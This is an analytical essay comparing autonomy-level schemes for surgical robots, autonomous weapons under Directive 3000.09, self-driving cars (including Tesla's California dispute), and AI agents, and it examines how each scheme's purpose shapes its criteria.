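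| Level | Robots | Share | Robots with clinical test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, robot assistance | 42 | 86% | 13 |
| 2, task autonomy | 4 | 8% | 3 |
| 3, conditional autonomy | 3 | 6% | 3 |
| 4 and 5 | 0 | 0% | |

Of the three robots at Level 3, one mills bone for knee and hip implants, one takes samples from the prostate, and one extracts hair follicles for transplants. None is the general-purpose robot surgeon that people tend to imagine at the higher levels.

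Lee and colleagues combined the 2017 editorial's levels with later versions, including those by Haidegger and by Attanasio and colleagues, and revised the result after talking to surgeons. Their definitions rely on the same functions that the IEC rates separately, which makes the steps between levels easier to see.

| Level | Who produces the plan | Who selects it | Who carries it out |
|---|---|---|---|
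| 1 | Surgeon | Surgeon | Surgeon, with the robot's help |
| 2 | Surgeon | Surgeon | Robot |
| 3 | Robot, which proposes several | Surgeon | Robot |
| 4 | Robot | Robot, if the surgeon approves | Robot |
| 5 | Robot | Robot | Robot |

Levels 3 and 4 are close together here. A surgeon picks from several plans at Level 3 and approves the robot's preferred plan at Level 4. Sharkey drew a similar line for weapons, between choosing from a list of targets and approving a single one. Producing only one plan can count toward a lower level on one scale and a higher level on another. The 2016 version of the stitching robot STAR was at Level 2 partly because it offered only one plan, whereas Lee and colleagues treat settling on one plan without help as a mark of Level 4. They also require a Level 4 robot to be able to finish the procedure if the surgeon never steps in.

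The 86% at Level 1 depends heavily on where the scale starts. In 2017, Yang and colleagues put remotely operated robots at Level 0, even if they scaled down the surgeon's hand movements. Lee and colleagues reserve Level 0 for operations without a robot and count remote operation as robot assistance. The da Vinci, which only moves when the surgeon moves, is therefore at Level 0 on Yang's scale and Level 1 on Lee's. The 2017 wording would have split the largest group in two, showing how many of these robots do more than copy the surgeon's hands.

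### How a robot gets its level

Each robot received the level of its most autonomous capability. For example, the CorPath GRX, a robot for treating the heart through the blood vessels, was rated Level 2 because it has a set of automated movements, even though the doctor works it with a joystick and a touch screen, which sounds like Level 1. SAE would rate each feature separately and give the robot no overall level. SAE's method is more useful for a hospital deciding how to train its staff, because the doctor needs to know which movements the robot will make by itself.

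Another Level 2 robot, the TMINI, is a handheld tool for knee surgery that compensates for movements of the surgeon's hand. The same scheme puts filtering out a tremor and restricting the surgeon's movements at Level 1. The TMINI was presumably rated higher because it follows a plan made from a scan, but the surgeon holds the tool the whole time, so someone else could reasonably have put it at Level 1. With only 49 robots, moving one to a different level changes a level's share by about two percentage points. The article does not report whether a second person, rating the robots independently, arrived at the same levels.

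The ratings were based on the summaries that companies file with the FDA and on manufacturers' and distributors' websites, which do not always match. Two robots had machine-learning features in their FDA documents, while the makers of three others advertised such features on their websites but did not mention them in the FDA summaries. One of those three is the hair-transplant robot at Level 3. Its listed features include an "intelligent hair transplant platform" that "learns new patterns", which reads like sales copy. Companies have an incentive to promote machine learning to customers and play it down to regulators, so a level based on both kinds of document may partly reflect marketing.

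Lee and colleagues see a trend towards greater autonomy. Their dates support this for Level 2, where three of the four robots received their first clearance in 2017 or later. The dates show hardly any trend at Level 3, where two of the robots date from 2011 and the third from 2015. The dates are also hard to use because the review groups older models with their latest versions, and a robot may have gained its planning software years after it first reached the market.

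### Three levels for milling bone

Different people's ratings are easiest to compare for bone milling. The surgeon approves a plan, the robot locates the bone, and then it cuts a cavity for the implant while the surgeon watches.

| Source | Robot | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Ficuciello and colleagues | ROBODOC | 2 |
| Lee and colleagues | TSolution One | 3 |
| *Surgery 4.0* | Active robots that mill bone | 4 |

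Differences between the models may explain some of this, but the reasons given for the ratings suggest that the definitions explain more. Ficuciello and colleagues rated how the robot carries out its task, while Lee and colleagues gave weight to software that designs the procedure around the patient's anatomy. The review *Surgery 4.0* considers whether the surgeon or the machine removes the tissue, so it also puts laser eye surgery at Level 4, since the surgeon sets the parameters and the laser does the rest. Under Lee and colleagues' definitions, a machine that needs the surgeon to supply its parameters would usually be at Level 2.

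The review by Lee and colleagues can therefore report no Level 4 robots in US practice while *Surgery 4.0* describes Level 4 as already routine. Part of the gap exists because Lee and colleagues left out radiation robots, which need no incision, and *Surgery 4.0* counts them. Most of the gap would remain if both reviews had covered the same machines.

*Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* describes the six levels as a simplification of the IEC's four ratings. For the bone-milling robots, four separate ratings would record that the robot cuts, that software may help to plan, and that a surgeon approves. Assigning a single level requires someone to decide which of these facts matters most.

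*Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery*, a later paper on chest surgery, repeats the figures from the 2024 review by Lee and colleagues, 86% of cleared robots at Level 1 and 6% at Level 3, without the list of robots behind them. It describes the Level 3 robots as able to perform tasks such as suturing, but none of the three in the review sutures. It also defines Level 3 as performing an entire task under supervision, which leaves out the robot's role in planning, while Lee and colleagues calculated the 6% using a different definition.

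### One risk class for all of them

The FDA regulates all 49 robots as Class II (moderate-risk) devices, whatever their level of autonomy. This follows the precedent of AESOP, which in 1993 became the first surgical robot the agency cleared. Forty-four of the 49 used the 510(k) route, in which a company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The other five used the De Novo route, for devices with no such equivalent.

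A robot's route through the FDA has little to do with its autonomy. All three Level 3 robots went through 510(k). Of the five that went through De Novo, four were at Level 1 and one, the AquaBeam water jet for the prostate, was at Level 2. The 510(k) route depends on similarity to an older device, and a robot that makes its own plans can still be similar enough. De Novo is for new types of device, which aren't necessarily more autonomous.

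Since 2015 the agency has preferred the term "robotically-assisted surgical devices" because it says the surgeon must directly and continuously control all of them. Seven of the 49 devices do not fit that description. With the TSolution One, for example, the surgeon watches a monitor and the cutting tool while the robot prepares the bone.

Lee and colleagues worry about "predicate creep". A company shows that a robot is equivalent to last year's model, which was equivalent to the one before, and after enough small steps the newest robot may be far more complex than the first. They suggest that levels of autonomy could help the FDA decide what a company must prove when a robot moves from one level to the next. This is a sensible use for a scale if people can agree on a robot's level, but the bone-milling case gives reason to doubt that they can.

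They also concede that risk depends on the procedure. A Level 3 robot that removes hair follicles can probably do less damage than a Level 1 robot inside someone's chest, which is a good reason for the FDA to keep classifying devices mainly by risk. Six of the seven robots at Levels 2 and 3 came with clinical test data, compared with 13 of the 42 at Level 1. Autonomy may therefore already have some influence on the evidence, though seven robots are too few to be sure.

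### Surveys of weapons

The Pentagon doesn't publish its weapon files, so researchers have to work from public sources. Boulanin and Verbruggen (2017) carried out the best-known survey, *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). They reported that the technology that lets a weapon acquire targets by itself had existed since the 1970s, but that in 2017 its performance still fell quickly in cluttered surroundings or bad weather. They concluded that people had to keep deciding what to attack.

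The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) appears to contradict that history. The Service, which does research for the US Congress, wrote in March 2026 that lethal autonomous weapons "are not yet in widespread development". The history covers autonomous functions, which are found in old and common weapons, while the primer covers whole weapons that are autonomous in the strictest sense of Directive 3000.09, of which there are very few. The Service treats weapons with a supervising operator as a separate group. A homing missile's seeker belongs in a history of autonomous targeting, even though the missile itself is usually semi-autonomous under the directive.

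*Increasing Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2021), by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, describes ten weapons chosen to represent a variety of capabilities, settings and countries of origin. They illustrate a new generation of weapons well, but ten chosen examples cannot show how common such weapons are or how fast their number is growing.

Two cases from the war in Ukraine, both described by Just Security, show how much a classification depends on facts that outsiders cannot check. In February 2025, Russia deployed the V2U, a loitering munition that Ukrainian intelligence considered autonomous. It can reportedly find, select and attack a target without a radio link to an operator. In June, Ukraine attacked airfields deep inside Russia with small quadcopters in Operation Spiderweb. Operators chose the final targets on screen, but each drone carried software that could identify and rank targets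 and correct the drone's path after it lost the signal.

Although the drones had much in common, under the directive the V2U would be autonomous and the quadcopters semi-autonomous, because a person had selected the targets in Spiderweb. The V2U's classification depends on Ukrainian intelligence's account, which outsiders cannot easily check.

### The record of senior reviews

Directive 3000.09 requires senior review for some autonomous weapons, which gives officials a reason to classify weapons by autonomy. In 2019, seven years after the directive was issued, a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that "no weapon has been required to undergo the Senior Review". Human Rights Watch cites a report from the same year in which the Congressional Research Service also said it knew of none.

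Breaking Defense suggested that either no proposed weapon had combined enough autonomy with the power to kill, or the department had waived the review for any that did. Another possible explanation is that the most advanced projects in 2023, such as the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft and the Navy's uncrewed ship Sea Hunter, were still in the science and technology phase, which includes laboratory work and field experiments. Michael Horowitz of the Pentagon pointed out that the directive does not cover that phase, so no review was due. Developers may also not have known how to get a review. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, said that the 2012 text did not tell them how to start one or whom to approach.

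A count of zero is therefore poor evidence of how many autonomous weapons the United States was building, and better evidence of where the category's boundary lay. In seven years, a rule that looked like a serious obstacle on paper had stopped no weapons and, as far as outsiders could tell, had not led to any reviews.

After 2019 the department became less forthcoming. Mary Wareham of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots said in January 2023 that the Pentagon had declined to discuss specific weapons when her group asked about past reviews. A spokesperson gave DefenseScoop (2023) much the same answer that September. According to the Congressional Research Service, senior officials had still not publicly confirmed by March 2026 whether the United States had or was developing such weapons. No approval, refusal or waiver under the directive appears to be public.

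The exemptions may also keep the number of reviews low. Zachary Kallenborn of George Mason University gave Breaking Defense the example of a robot dog that carries supplies. Under the 2023 exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles, its owners could fit it with an operator-supervised autonomous cannon without senior approval. If the dog wandered near enemy tanks, it could fight them. The exemption covers only materiel targets, but tanks usually have people inside, and in enemy territory almost any shot could count as self-defence. Kallenborn's reading is probably broader than the department would accept, but the text does not rule it out.

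### What Congress now asks for

Congress has responded by asking for information, through three annual defence laws.

| Fiscal year of the law | What the department must provide |
|---|---|
| 2024 | Notice of any change to the directive within 30 days, with the reasons |
| 2025 | A report every year until the end of 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons |
| 2026 | Notice of any waiver |

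The 2026 law also amends the previous year's reporting requirement to include legal reviews, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, an entry in a database of AI laws. The annual reports go to the defence committees, which can see what reporters could not. But the committees may not all be counting the same weapons, because the directive classes supervised weapons as autonomous and the Congressional Research Service puts them in a separate group. A report that used the directive's classification could be much longer than one that used the Research Service's.

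Lawmakers proposed going further in 2026. The House Armed Services Committee's defence bill for 2027 would have the Pentagon extend the directive to mission planning. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute called this a "big change" in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The Senate's version would require the department to report incidents involving autonomous weapons and share details of its AI safety tests, according to NOTUS. Senators Coons and Reed separately introduced the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, which would set requirements for reviewing and verifying such weapons.

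In a June 12 letter to the Secretary of Defense, Gallego (2026) asked in a single question how an updated directive would prevent attacks on US troops by autonomous weapons, by semi-autonomous weapons, or on the recommendation of targeting software. The distinction between them matters little to a soldier at risk from a mistaken strike, but it determines which weapons senior officials must review. Gallego did not ask which weapons had been through that review.

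### Tesla's Level 2 in California

With cars, the maker assigns the level, because J3016 goes by what the designers intended. In California, for example, a company can gain or lose by the level it chooses.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) requires companies that test autonomous vehicles to report each year how often the human driver took over. Tesla reported few autonomous test miles. The company said it tested its autonomous system on private roads in California and in states that did not require the same disclosures, according to Electrek, a news site on electric vehicles. The features it sold to customers, Autopilot and Full Self-Driving, counted as Level 2 driver assistance. In a letter to the DMV, Tesla also classed City Streets, the feature that steers through ordinary urban traffic, as Level 2, the car site Muscle Cars & Trucks reported.

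In January 2022 the DMV told Tesla that it was reconsidering. According to Insurance Journal (2022), if the department decided that the cars were autonomous, Tesla would have to disclose every crash on public roads, even those under manual control. The public could then read those reports, along with data on how often drivers disengaged the system. Tesla answered that the features "require a fully attentive driver".

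J3016 supports Tesla's position if City Streets was a finished product that needed supervision. But if it was an early version of a driverless system, it was already at Level 4, like any prototype designed for that level, and Tesla's customers were doing the safety driver's job. In both cases, a bystander would see a car driving itself while somebody watches. The level therefore depends on what Tesla intended the software to become, and the main evidence of that came from Tesla itself.

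The product names contradicted the letter. CleanTechnica (2016) reported that the DMV had drafted a rule that would have reserved "self-driving" and "autopilot" in advertising for cars at Level 3 or above. The DMV already considered Autopilot a Level 2 system. It later brought a case over Tesla's marketing from May 2021 onwards. In *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, the department announced its decision that the names "autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" were misleading for features that only assist a driver.

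The DMV adopted the findings an administrative judge had proposed but softened the penalty. It permanently stayed the suspension of Tesla's licence to manufacture and gave the company 60 days to deal with the name "Autopilot". Tesla then made changes and kept its licence, according to the department's notice *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension*.

Calling its software Level 2 helped Tesla in the dispute over testing rules, which did not cover that level, but made the software's names hard to defend, since a Level 2 car does not drive itself. Had the DMV classed the software as autonomous, the names would have been easier to justify, but Tesla would have owed the state its crash reports. J3016 does not say who might correct a company that picks too low a level. The case shows that a regulator can reopen the matter, as California's did. The published decision, however, was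 about what the names told buyers, so it did not have to change the level Tesla had chosen.

### A legal role instead of a level

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 defines self-driving without numbered levels. A vehicle counts as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally while nobody monitors it or its surroundings in order to step in immediately. This test is close to SAE's boundary between Levels 2 and 3, but the Act considers what the vehicle can do as well as what its designers intended. The vehicle must also be authorised before the law treats it as self-driving.

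The person in the driving seat of such a car is the "user-in-charge". While the authorised feature is driving, that person is generally immune from prosecution for how the car drives. If the car asks the user-in-charge to take over, the immunity ends when the time allowed for the handover runs out. The Act provides for licensed operators on journeys that need no user-in-charge. It also lets ministers reserve certain marketing terms for authorised vehicles. California's 2016 draft would have imposed a similar restriction based on a vehicle's level.

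The user-in-charge resembles SAE's fallback-ready user, but the role carries legal consequences, which SAE deliberately left out. The role can also apply in a car that would reach safety without help. SAE would class that car as Level 4 and the person in the front seat as a passenger. The change of role is more useful to a court than the SAE level, because it determines when a person stops being responsible for the driving and when that responsibility returns.

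## Why the three scales diverge

British lawmakers did not need numbered levels because they mainly had to settle legal responsibility. SAE, the surgical researchers and the Pentagon each had a different purpose. Applying the main question behind each of their schemes to the same machines is the easiest way to see how far the schemes disagree.

### Five machines and three questions

A level in J3016 depends mainly on who performs the task and who is the fallback. The middle levels of the 2017 surgical scale depend on who makes the plan and who chooses it. A weapon's class under Directive 3000.09 depends on who selects its target.

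The table applies all three questions to five machines. The missile locks on after launch, and the motorway system leaves overtaking to the driver. The numbers in brackets rank the machines within each column, and a higher number means a person has less to do. The scoring is the author's own, and none of the bodies behind the schemes has endorsed it.

| Machine | Who performs the task, and who is the fallback? | Who makes the plan, and who chooses it? | Who selects the object? |
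|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxi | The taxi does both (3) | The taxi does both (3) | No sensible answer |
| Hands-off motorway assistance | The car steers; the driver watches and takes over (1) | The driver does both (1) | No sensible answer |
| Suturing robot (STAR) | The robot stitches; the operator watches and corrects it (1) | The robot makes plans; the operator chooses (2) | The surgeon (1) |
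| Homing missile | The missile flies itself; nobody can take over (3) | The crew does both (1) | The crew (1) |
| Ship's point-defence gun in automatic mode | The gun tracks and fires; the crew can step in (2) | The gun does both (3) | The gun (2) |

The questions about fallback and planning apply to all five machines, so the orders they give can be compared for ten pairs of machines. The question about the object applies to only three machines, so it can be compared with each of the other two questions for three pairs, which adds six comparisons. Of the 16 comparisons, seven give the same order, six involve a tie, and three give opposite orders.

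All three reversals involve the missile. It ranks above the gun on fallback because nobody can take over after launch, whereas the gun's crew can step in. It ranks below the gun on both planning and selection because the missile's crew made those decisions before firing. It also ranks above the suturing robot on fallback but below it on planning.

These reversals depend on giving the missile a 3 for fallback. J3016 requires a Level 4 system to bring itself to a safe stop, and a missile that loses its target may have no safe way to do that. A strict reader could therefore leave that cell blank, which would remove all the reversals. The fallback ratings for the robot and the gun are also doubtful, but rating the robot one rank higher or the gun one rank lower would not remove any reversals.

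The last column has no answer for the two cars because a car does not act on an object as a needle or a missile does. SAE International leaves the choice of destination out of the driving task, so treating the destination as the object would rate something that J3016 does not cover. If it did count, the taxi would get a 1 because the passenger selects the destination, and there would be a fourth reversal, between the taxi and the gun.

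The schemes therefore contradict each other outright less often than their vocabulary suggests. More often, two machines are alike on one question but differ on another. For example, the taxi and the gun both make and choose their own plans, but only the gun has people ready to step in.

### What each document was for

The simplest explanation for the different questions is that the documents had different purposes. SAE International lists four for J3016: clarifying the driver's role while a system is engaged, settling questions of scope for people who write laws and standards, providing a framework for technical specifications, and establishing a stable shorthand. It also wanted the levels to be useful to engineers, lawyers, journalists and the public.

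Levels based on roles directly serve the first of these purposes. *From driving automation systems to autonomous vehicles* describes the system as assisting the driver at Levels 1 and 2, and the driver as ultimately assisting the system at Level 3. SAE adopted most of its levels from a German study of traffic law, which also supports this explanation.

Yang and colleagues wanted to start a discussion about regulating future medical robots. They expected robots to take over more of the manual work, leaving specialists to focus mostly on diagnosis and decision-making, and surgeons' basic skills might decline as a result. They also thought some devices had already reached Level 3. A scale that only measured who moves the instruments would have been little help in discussing more autonomous robots, which may be why their upper levels depend on who plans and decides.

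The US Department of Defense wrote its directive partly to reduce failures that could lead to "unintended engagements". It defines these as uses of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target, including unacceptable harm to bystanders. Whether a weapon hits what somebody intended depends first on who selected the target, so this purpose leads almost directly to classifying weapons by who makes that selection.

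Purpose explains the directive's limits less well. The directive excludes mines without giving a reason, although a mine explodes without anyone selecting its victim and could easily cause an unintended engagement. It also exempts some supervised defensive weapons from senior review even though they select their own targets. The department was balancing the risk of mistakes against the need to fight. According to the directive's glossary, minimising failures does not mean "never engaging targets".

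### Other differences between the schemes

The documents also differ in ways that have little to do with their stated purposes.

| | J3016 | Surgical scale of 2017 | Directive 3000.09 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What receives a class | A feature, while it is engaged | A robot | A weapon system, with all its intended modes |
| Who assigns the class | The manufacturer | Nobody in particular | The part of the military that proposes the weapon, with advice if it asks |
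| What follows from the class | Nothing directly | Nothing | Senior review, unless the weapon is exempt |
| Whether designers can bound the conditions in advance | Usually, and the bounds accompany the level | Sometimes, but the scale omits them | Partly: they can limit time and area, but not what the enemy does |
| Whether there is an adversary | No | No | Yes |

Each scheme classifies the unit that suits the people who use the result. A driver needs to know what to do now, so J3016 rates the engaged feature. If SAE rated whole cars by their most advanced feature, a car with automatic valet parking could be Level 4 even on the motorway, and its driver might stop watching the road. Pentagon officials have to approve a weapon before anyone develops it, so they need a class that covers every mode its crew might later switch on.

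The consequences of assigning a system to a class affect how carefully that class has to be defined. Yang and colleagues left "medical decisions" undefined, which did no harm in 2017. If the US medical regulator used the levels to decide how much evidence a company must provide, manufacturers would soon argue about what the phrase means. But consequences do not explain why a scheme uses one criterion rather than another. The Pentagon could instead have required senior review for any weapon that nobody can stop after launch, which would have included many homing missiles.

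Engineers can often limit in advance the conditions in which a driving feature operates. In one of SAE International's examples, a fleet of Level 4 vehicles runs on a closed campus, and a dispatcher checks that each vehicle is ready before engaging its system. Yang and colleagues thought the variety of medical tasks and settings needed a separate set of general categories, but they did not include any in their levels.

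Designers can also limit the conditions in which some medical devices operate. Software that screens photographs of the eye for one disease works in narrower conditions than a driverless taxi in a city. Whether designers can set such limits depends more on the device's job than on its field.

Borrowing also helps explain why the schemes look more alike than they are. The surgical scale has six numbered levels because J3016 did, although it measures something else. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026), which adapts J3016 to organisations' computer systems, warns that the transfer is "not mechanical" and replaces the missing parts. The range in which a policy is valid takes the place of the operational design domain, and restoring the system to an earlier stable state takes the place of the fallback.

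Even this careful adaptation changed what the levels measure. At Level 2 of the adapted scale, the system only recommends actions and a person decides, whereas a Level 2 car steers itself while a person watches. The adapted Levels 3 and 4 differ in how critical the system's actions may be, which J3016 does not grade.

### The effect of an adversary

Weapons face an enemy, which changes what counts as a failure. SAE International defines a vehicle system failure as a malfunction, such as a broken camera, a faulty radar sensor or a loss of electrical power. The US Department of Defense counts human error and software mistakes as causes of failure, but also jamming, decoys and cyber-attacks.

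Suppose a decoy draws a missile away from a warship and onto a fishing boat. Every part of the missile has worked, so it would not have signalled a malfunction even if someone had been ready to take over. A classification based on fallback would miss the problem, which is that the missile hit something nobody had selected. Limits set in advance on operating conditions are also less dependable against an enemy, who will look for situations the designers left out. The directive therefore treats new countermeasures as a possible reason for another review.

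The presence of an adversary helps explain why weapons have rules about testing and repeated review that the schemes for cars and surgical robots lack. It does not explain where the boundary between the weapon classes lies, because decoys can fool a semi-autonomous missile as easily as an autonomous one, yet only the autonomous one may need senior review.

### A check within one field

Medical scales do not all agree, so the field alone cannot explain why the three scales diverge. The eye-screening software has the lowest autonomous grade in the American Medical Association's taxonomy but the second-highest level on the clinical AI scale of Bitterman, Aerts and Mak. The software, patients and conditions are the same in both cases, and neither case involves an adversary.

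Of the two scales, only the medical association's is for billing. Little else differs between them, so the comparison is good evidence that a scale's purpose matters.

Electronic stability control is a similar case in driving. The US road-safety regulator counted it as automation, but SAE does not. A safety regulator has good reason to count a system that prevents crashes, whereas the first purpose SAE listed was to clarify the driver's role.

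Purpose doesn't explain everything either. The versions of the six surgical levels were written for broadly similar purposes, yet researchers have disagreed by as much as two levels about robots that mill bone. Each rating is defensible, and no regulator or court needed the researchers to agree. A scheme's purpose seems to explain which question it depends on better than its field does, but authors with the same purpose can still choose differently.

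### ALFUS, a framework for every unmanned system

Several groups have tried to avoid these differences with a general scheme. One of the most ambitious is *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (Huang, Messina and Albus, 2007), produced for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. It came out of 17 workshops that began in 2003. People from more than 20 government organisations attended the first. The aim was to establish common terms and measurements for unmanned systems in war, manufacturing, medicine, and search and rescue.

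The framework rates a system on the complexity of its missions, the complexity of its surroundings, and its independence from people. Independence alone would not be enough, because a washing machine needs nobody during a wash cycle, but few engineers would call it highly autonomous. The group eventually renamed its central concept from "levels of autonomy" to "contextual autonomous capability".

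J3016 only requires designers to state the conditions, whereas Huang and colleagues proposed measuring the complexity of the surroundings. Their measure divides the number of moves a robot could make by the number that would be correct. In an open field every move may be correct, so the complexity is 1. If only one move in 20 is correct, the complexity is 20. But a railway and a tunnel through rubble can both score 1, although the tunnel is much harder to get through, so the proposal also needs a separate grade for difficulty.

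Combining the measurements is harder, because different designs can have the same total. One design could score 5, 5 and 5 for mission, surroundings and independence, another 2, 5 and 8, and a third 7, 2 and 6. All three add up to 15, but the second does simple missions almost alone, while the third does complex missions in easy surroundings. Huang and colleagues thought a single index would probably be too simple, and left open whether such a total means anything.

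The group had also not yet decided what the weights should add up to when scoring individual tasks. In one example, a task scores 6 on a measure with a weight of 1 and 8 on a measure with a weight of 1.2. Its combined score is (6 × 1 + 8 × 1.2) / 2 = 7.8. An ordinary weighted average, which divides by the sum of the weights, would give about 7.1. With the published method, a task that scored 10 on both measures would get 11 on a ten-point scale.

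The greatest loss for comparing weapons is the distinction between authority and involvement. The framework measures independence partly by the share of the mission during which people interact with the machine. This share is 66–95% at reference level 1, 6–35% at level 7, and close to zero at level 10.

Suppose a gun needs a crew member to approve its shot, which takes three seconds of a 60-second engagement. The crew interacts with the gun for only 5% of the time, so it appears highly independent. A second gun that fires without approval while the crew watches throughout appears hardly independent if watching counts as interaction. The directive, however, treats the second gun as the more autonomous one. The framework also lists human approval of decisions at level 4, but for the first gun that indicator would simply conflict with the one based on interaction time.

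The framework also covers less than its name suggests. Huang and colleagues exclude missiles, rockets and artillery from unmanned systems, and vehicles while under manned control. That leaves out two of the five machines in the table, the homing missile and the motorway assistance, and perhaps the ship's gun. Rules of engagement and adversaries are among dozens of factors that make a mission or its surroundings complex, so the framework gives no special weight to who selects a target.

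Huang and colleagues asked whether an ant and an unmanned vehicle have the same level of autonomy if both act entirely alone. They concluded that the number might be the same but the contexts were completely different. They were also unsure whether different programmes could compare their scores. Their framework is therefore more useful as a checklist for one project than as a ranking of unrelated machines.

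The working group later became a subcommittee of SAE's committee on unmanned systems, according to the record of its terminology volume, *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework Volume I* (Huang, 2004). SAE has therefore hosted both a general approach and the levels for driving. Industries have continued to write their own scales. For example, ISO's *Earth-moving machinery — Vocabulary and taxonomy for automation and autonomy* (2025) defines levels for that machinery alone.

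### ISO/IEC 22989, a vocabulary for AI

A vocabulary can be more general than a scale because it does not have to measure anything. The standard ISO/IEC 22989, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), defines terms for AI in any kind of organisation. It notes that AI systems operate with varying levels of automation and sharply distinguishes automation from autonomy.

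A process is automated if it works without human intervention under specified conditions. A system is autonomous only if it can change its goal or its intended domain of use without outside intervention, control or oversight. The standard calls a system that operates under these outside constraints "heteronomous".

By this definition, none of the five machines is autonomous, because people set each machine's purpose and the limits on its use. The taxi cannot decide to leave its service area and deliver parcels instead, and the gun cannot decide to defend a different ship. The definition is close to the legal sense of autonomy as self-governance.

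ISO/IEC therefore distinguishes between working alone and choosing one's own purpose, while the surgical scale and the directive do not. But its definition of "autonomous" doesn't separate any of the machines that regulators are trying to tell apart. Under that definition, for example, a government could truthfully declare that it had no autonomous weapons while its ships carried guns that select their own targets.

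*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), which covers general-purpose AI, cites the ISO/IEC definition as an example of defining autonomy by the absence of human oversight. It proposes grading supervision and capability separately. Its six levels of autonomy are based on properties such as whether a system can learn during operation and whether it can copy or modify itself without human help.

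Grading capability and supervision separately avoids the common mistake of treating less supervision as more capability. A surgical robot that no longer needs approval to act is less supervised but no more capable. A surgeon could not tell from its capability level whether to watch it, so a hospital would still need the supervision grade.

### Levels for AI agents

Scales for AI agents (programs that use AI models and software tools to carry out tasks) are even newer than those for cars and robots, and they already differ from one another. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compiles scales based on the range of tasks the system performs, the role of the AI, or the role of the user. On the scale Morris and colleagues proposed in 2023, a level 2 AI is a "consultant" that does substantial work only when a person calls on it.

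Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, also use the word "consultant" for the user at level 3 of their scale, where the agent leads the work and asks for advice. They define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement. To illustrate the levels, they imagine an agent that is asked at each level to help explain how generative AI has affected the US economy.

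| Level | User's role | How they divide the research | How the user can steer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and leads; the agent suggests searches and summarises reports | Full control throughout |
| 2 | Collaborator | They agree a plan and split the tasks | Edit the agent's work or take it over |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and leads, and asks for advice | Comment, pause, or request changes |
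| 4 | Approver | The agent works alone unless it needs a password or a decision | Approve or reject |
| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything | Read the logs, or use an emergency off-switch |

Feng and colleagues conclude that autonomy can be a design decision separate from capability, because the model, its tools and its surroundings stay the same at all five levels. The ship's gun, with its two modes, supports this conclusion. Feng and colleagues also distinguish autonomy from "agency", the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. An agent that can only use a calculator has little agency, but it has high autonomy if it runs all day unsupervised.

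Basing levels on the user's role keeps J3016's most useful feature, which is that people know from the level what they have to do. The scheme also applies to machines it was not designed for. The driver using motorway assistance is a collaborator who can take over at any time. The operator who picks STAR's plan is somewhere between a consultant and an approver, and the crew watching the gun are observers who can switch it off.

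The homing missile fits the scale of Feng and colleagues worst. Its crew may not even have an off-switch after launch, so it belongs at Level 5 or beyond, although the Pentagon calls it semi-autonomous. On this scale, the crew's choice of target is part of the initial request, and the level describes only what the user does afterwards. The level therefore does not distinguish a weapon that receives a target from one that finds its own. It also leaves out people who are not users, such as a pedestrian or someone near the target.

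The agent scale also omits J3016's fallback. A Level 5 car has to be able to stop safely, whereas a Level 5 agent that meets an obstacle keeps trying until it solves the problem or finds a way around it. The difference hardly matters when the task is a report on the economy, but an agent that handles payments might do less harm by stopping.

Another difficulty is that the user may not be a person. Feng and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that passes a patient's question to a specialised medical agent, which makes the chatbot the medical agent's user. If the chatbot works alone at Level 5 and directs every step of a Level 1 medical agent, no person is directing the medical agent, even though it has the lowest possible level. A low level therefore guarantees human control only if somebody checks that the user is a person.

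Feng and colleagues also propose changing who assigns the class. A developer would submit its agent to an outside body, such as a government institute or a non-profit, with evidence that the agent does not exceed a certain level. The body would test the agent and issue a certificate stating the highest level at which the agent may operate. A new tool or a new setting could invalidate the certificate. This scheme is closer to the Pentagon's rule that a substantially changed weapon needs a new review than to J3016, under which the manufacturer assigns the level.

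The proposed test for AI agents does not quite match the definition of autonomy it is based on. Evaluators first run the agent without help and rate it Level 5 if it reaches a chosen success rate. If it fails, they add user involvement step by step until it succeeds. An agent designed to work alone but not very good at its job would fail the first round, even though its user has only ever been an observer. Under J3016, by contrast, a feature designed for Level 5 keeps its level even when it meets a road it cannot manage.

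The result also depends on the success rate the evaluators require. An agent that completes 70% of its tasks alone would be Level 5 if the required rate were 60%, but not if it were 90%. The test therefore measures how much help an agent needs, which depends partly on its capability, while the levels are supposed to describe how much involvement its designers have given the user.

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts these levels for companies that build their own agents and requires more rigorous governance at higher levels. But Feng and colleagues warn that a Level 4 agent may be about as risky as a Level 5 one if the user only has to give a simple approval. If the rules were much stricter at Level 5, a developer could avoid them by adding an approval button, even if users pressed it without reading what they were approving.
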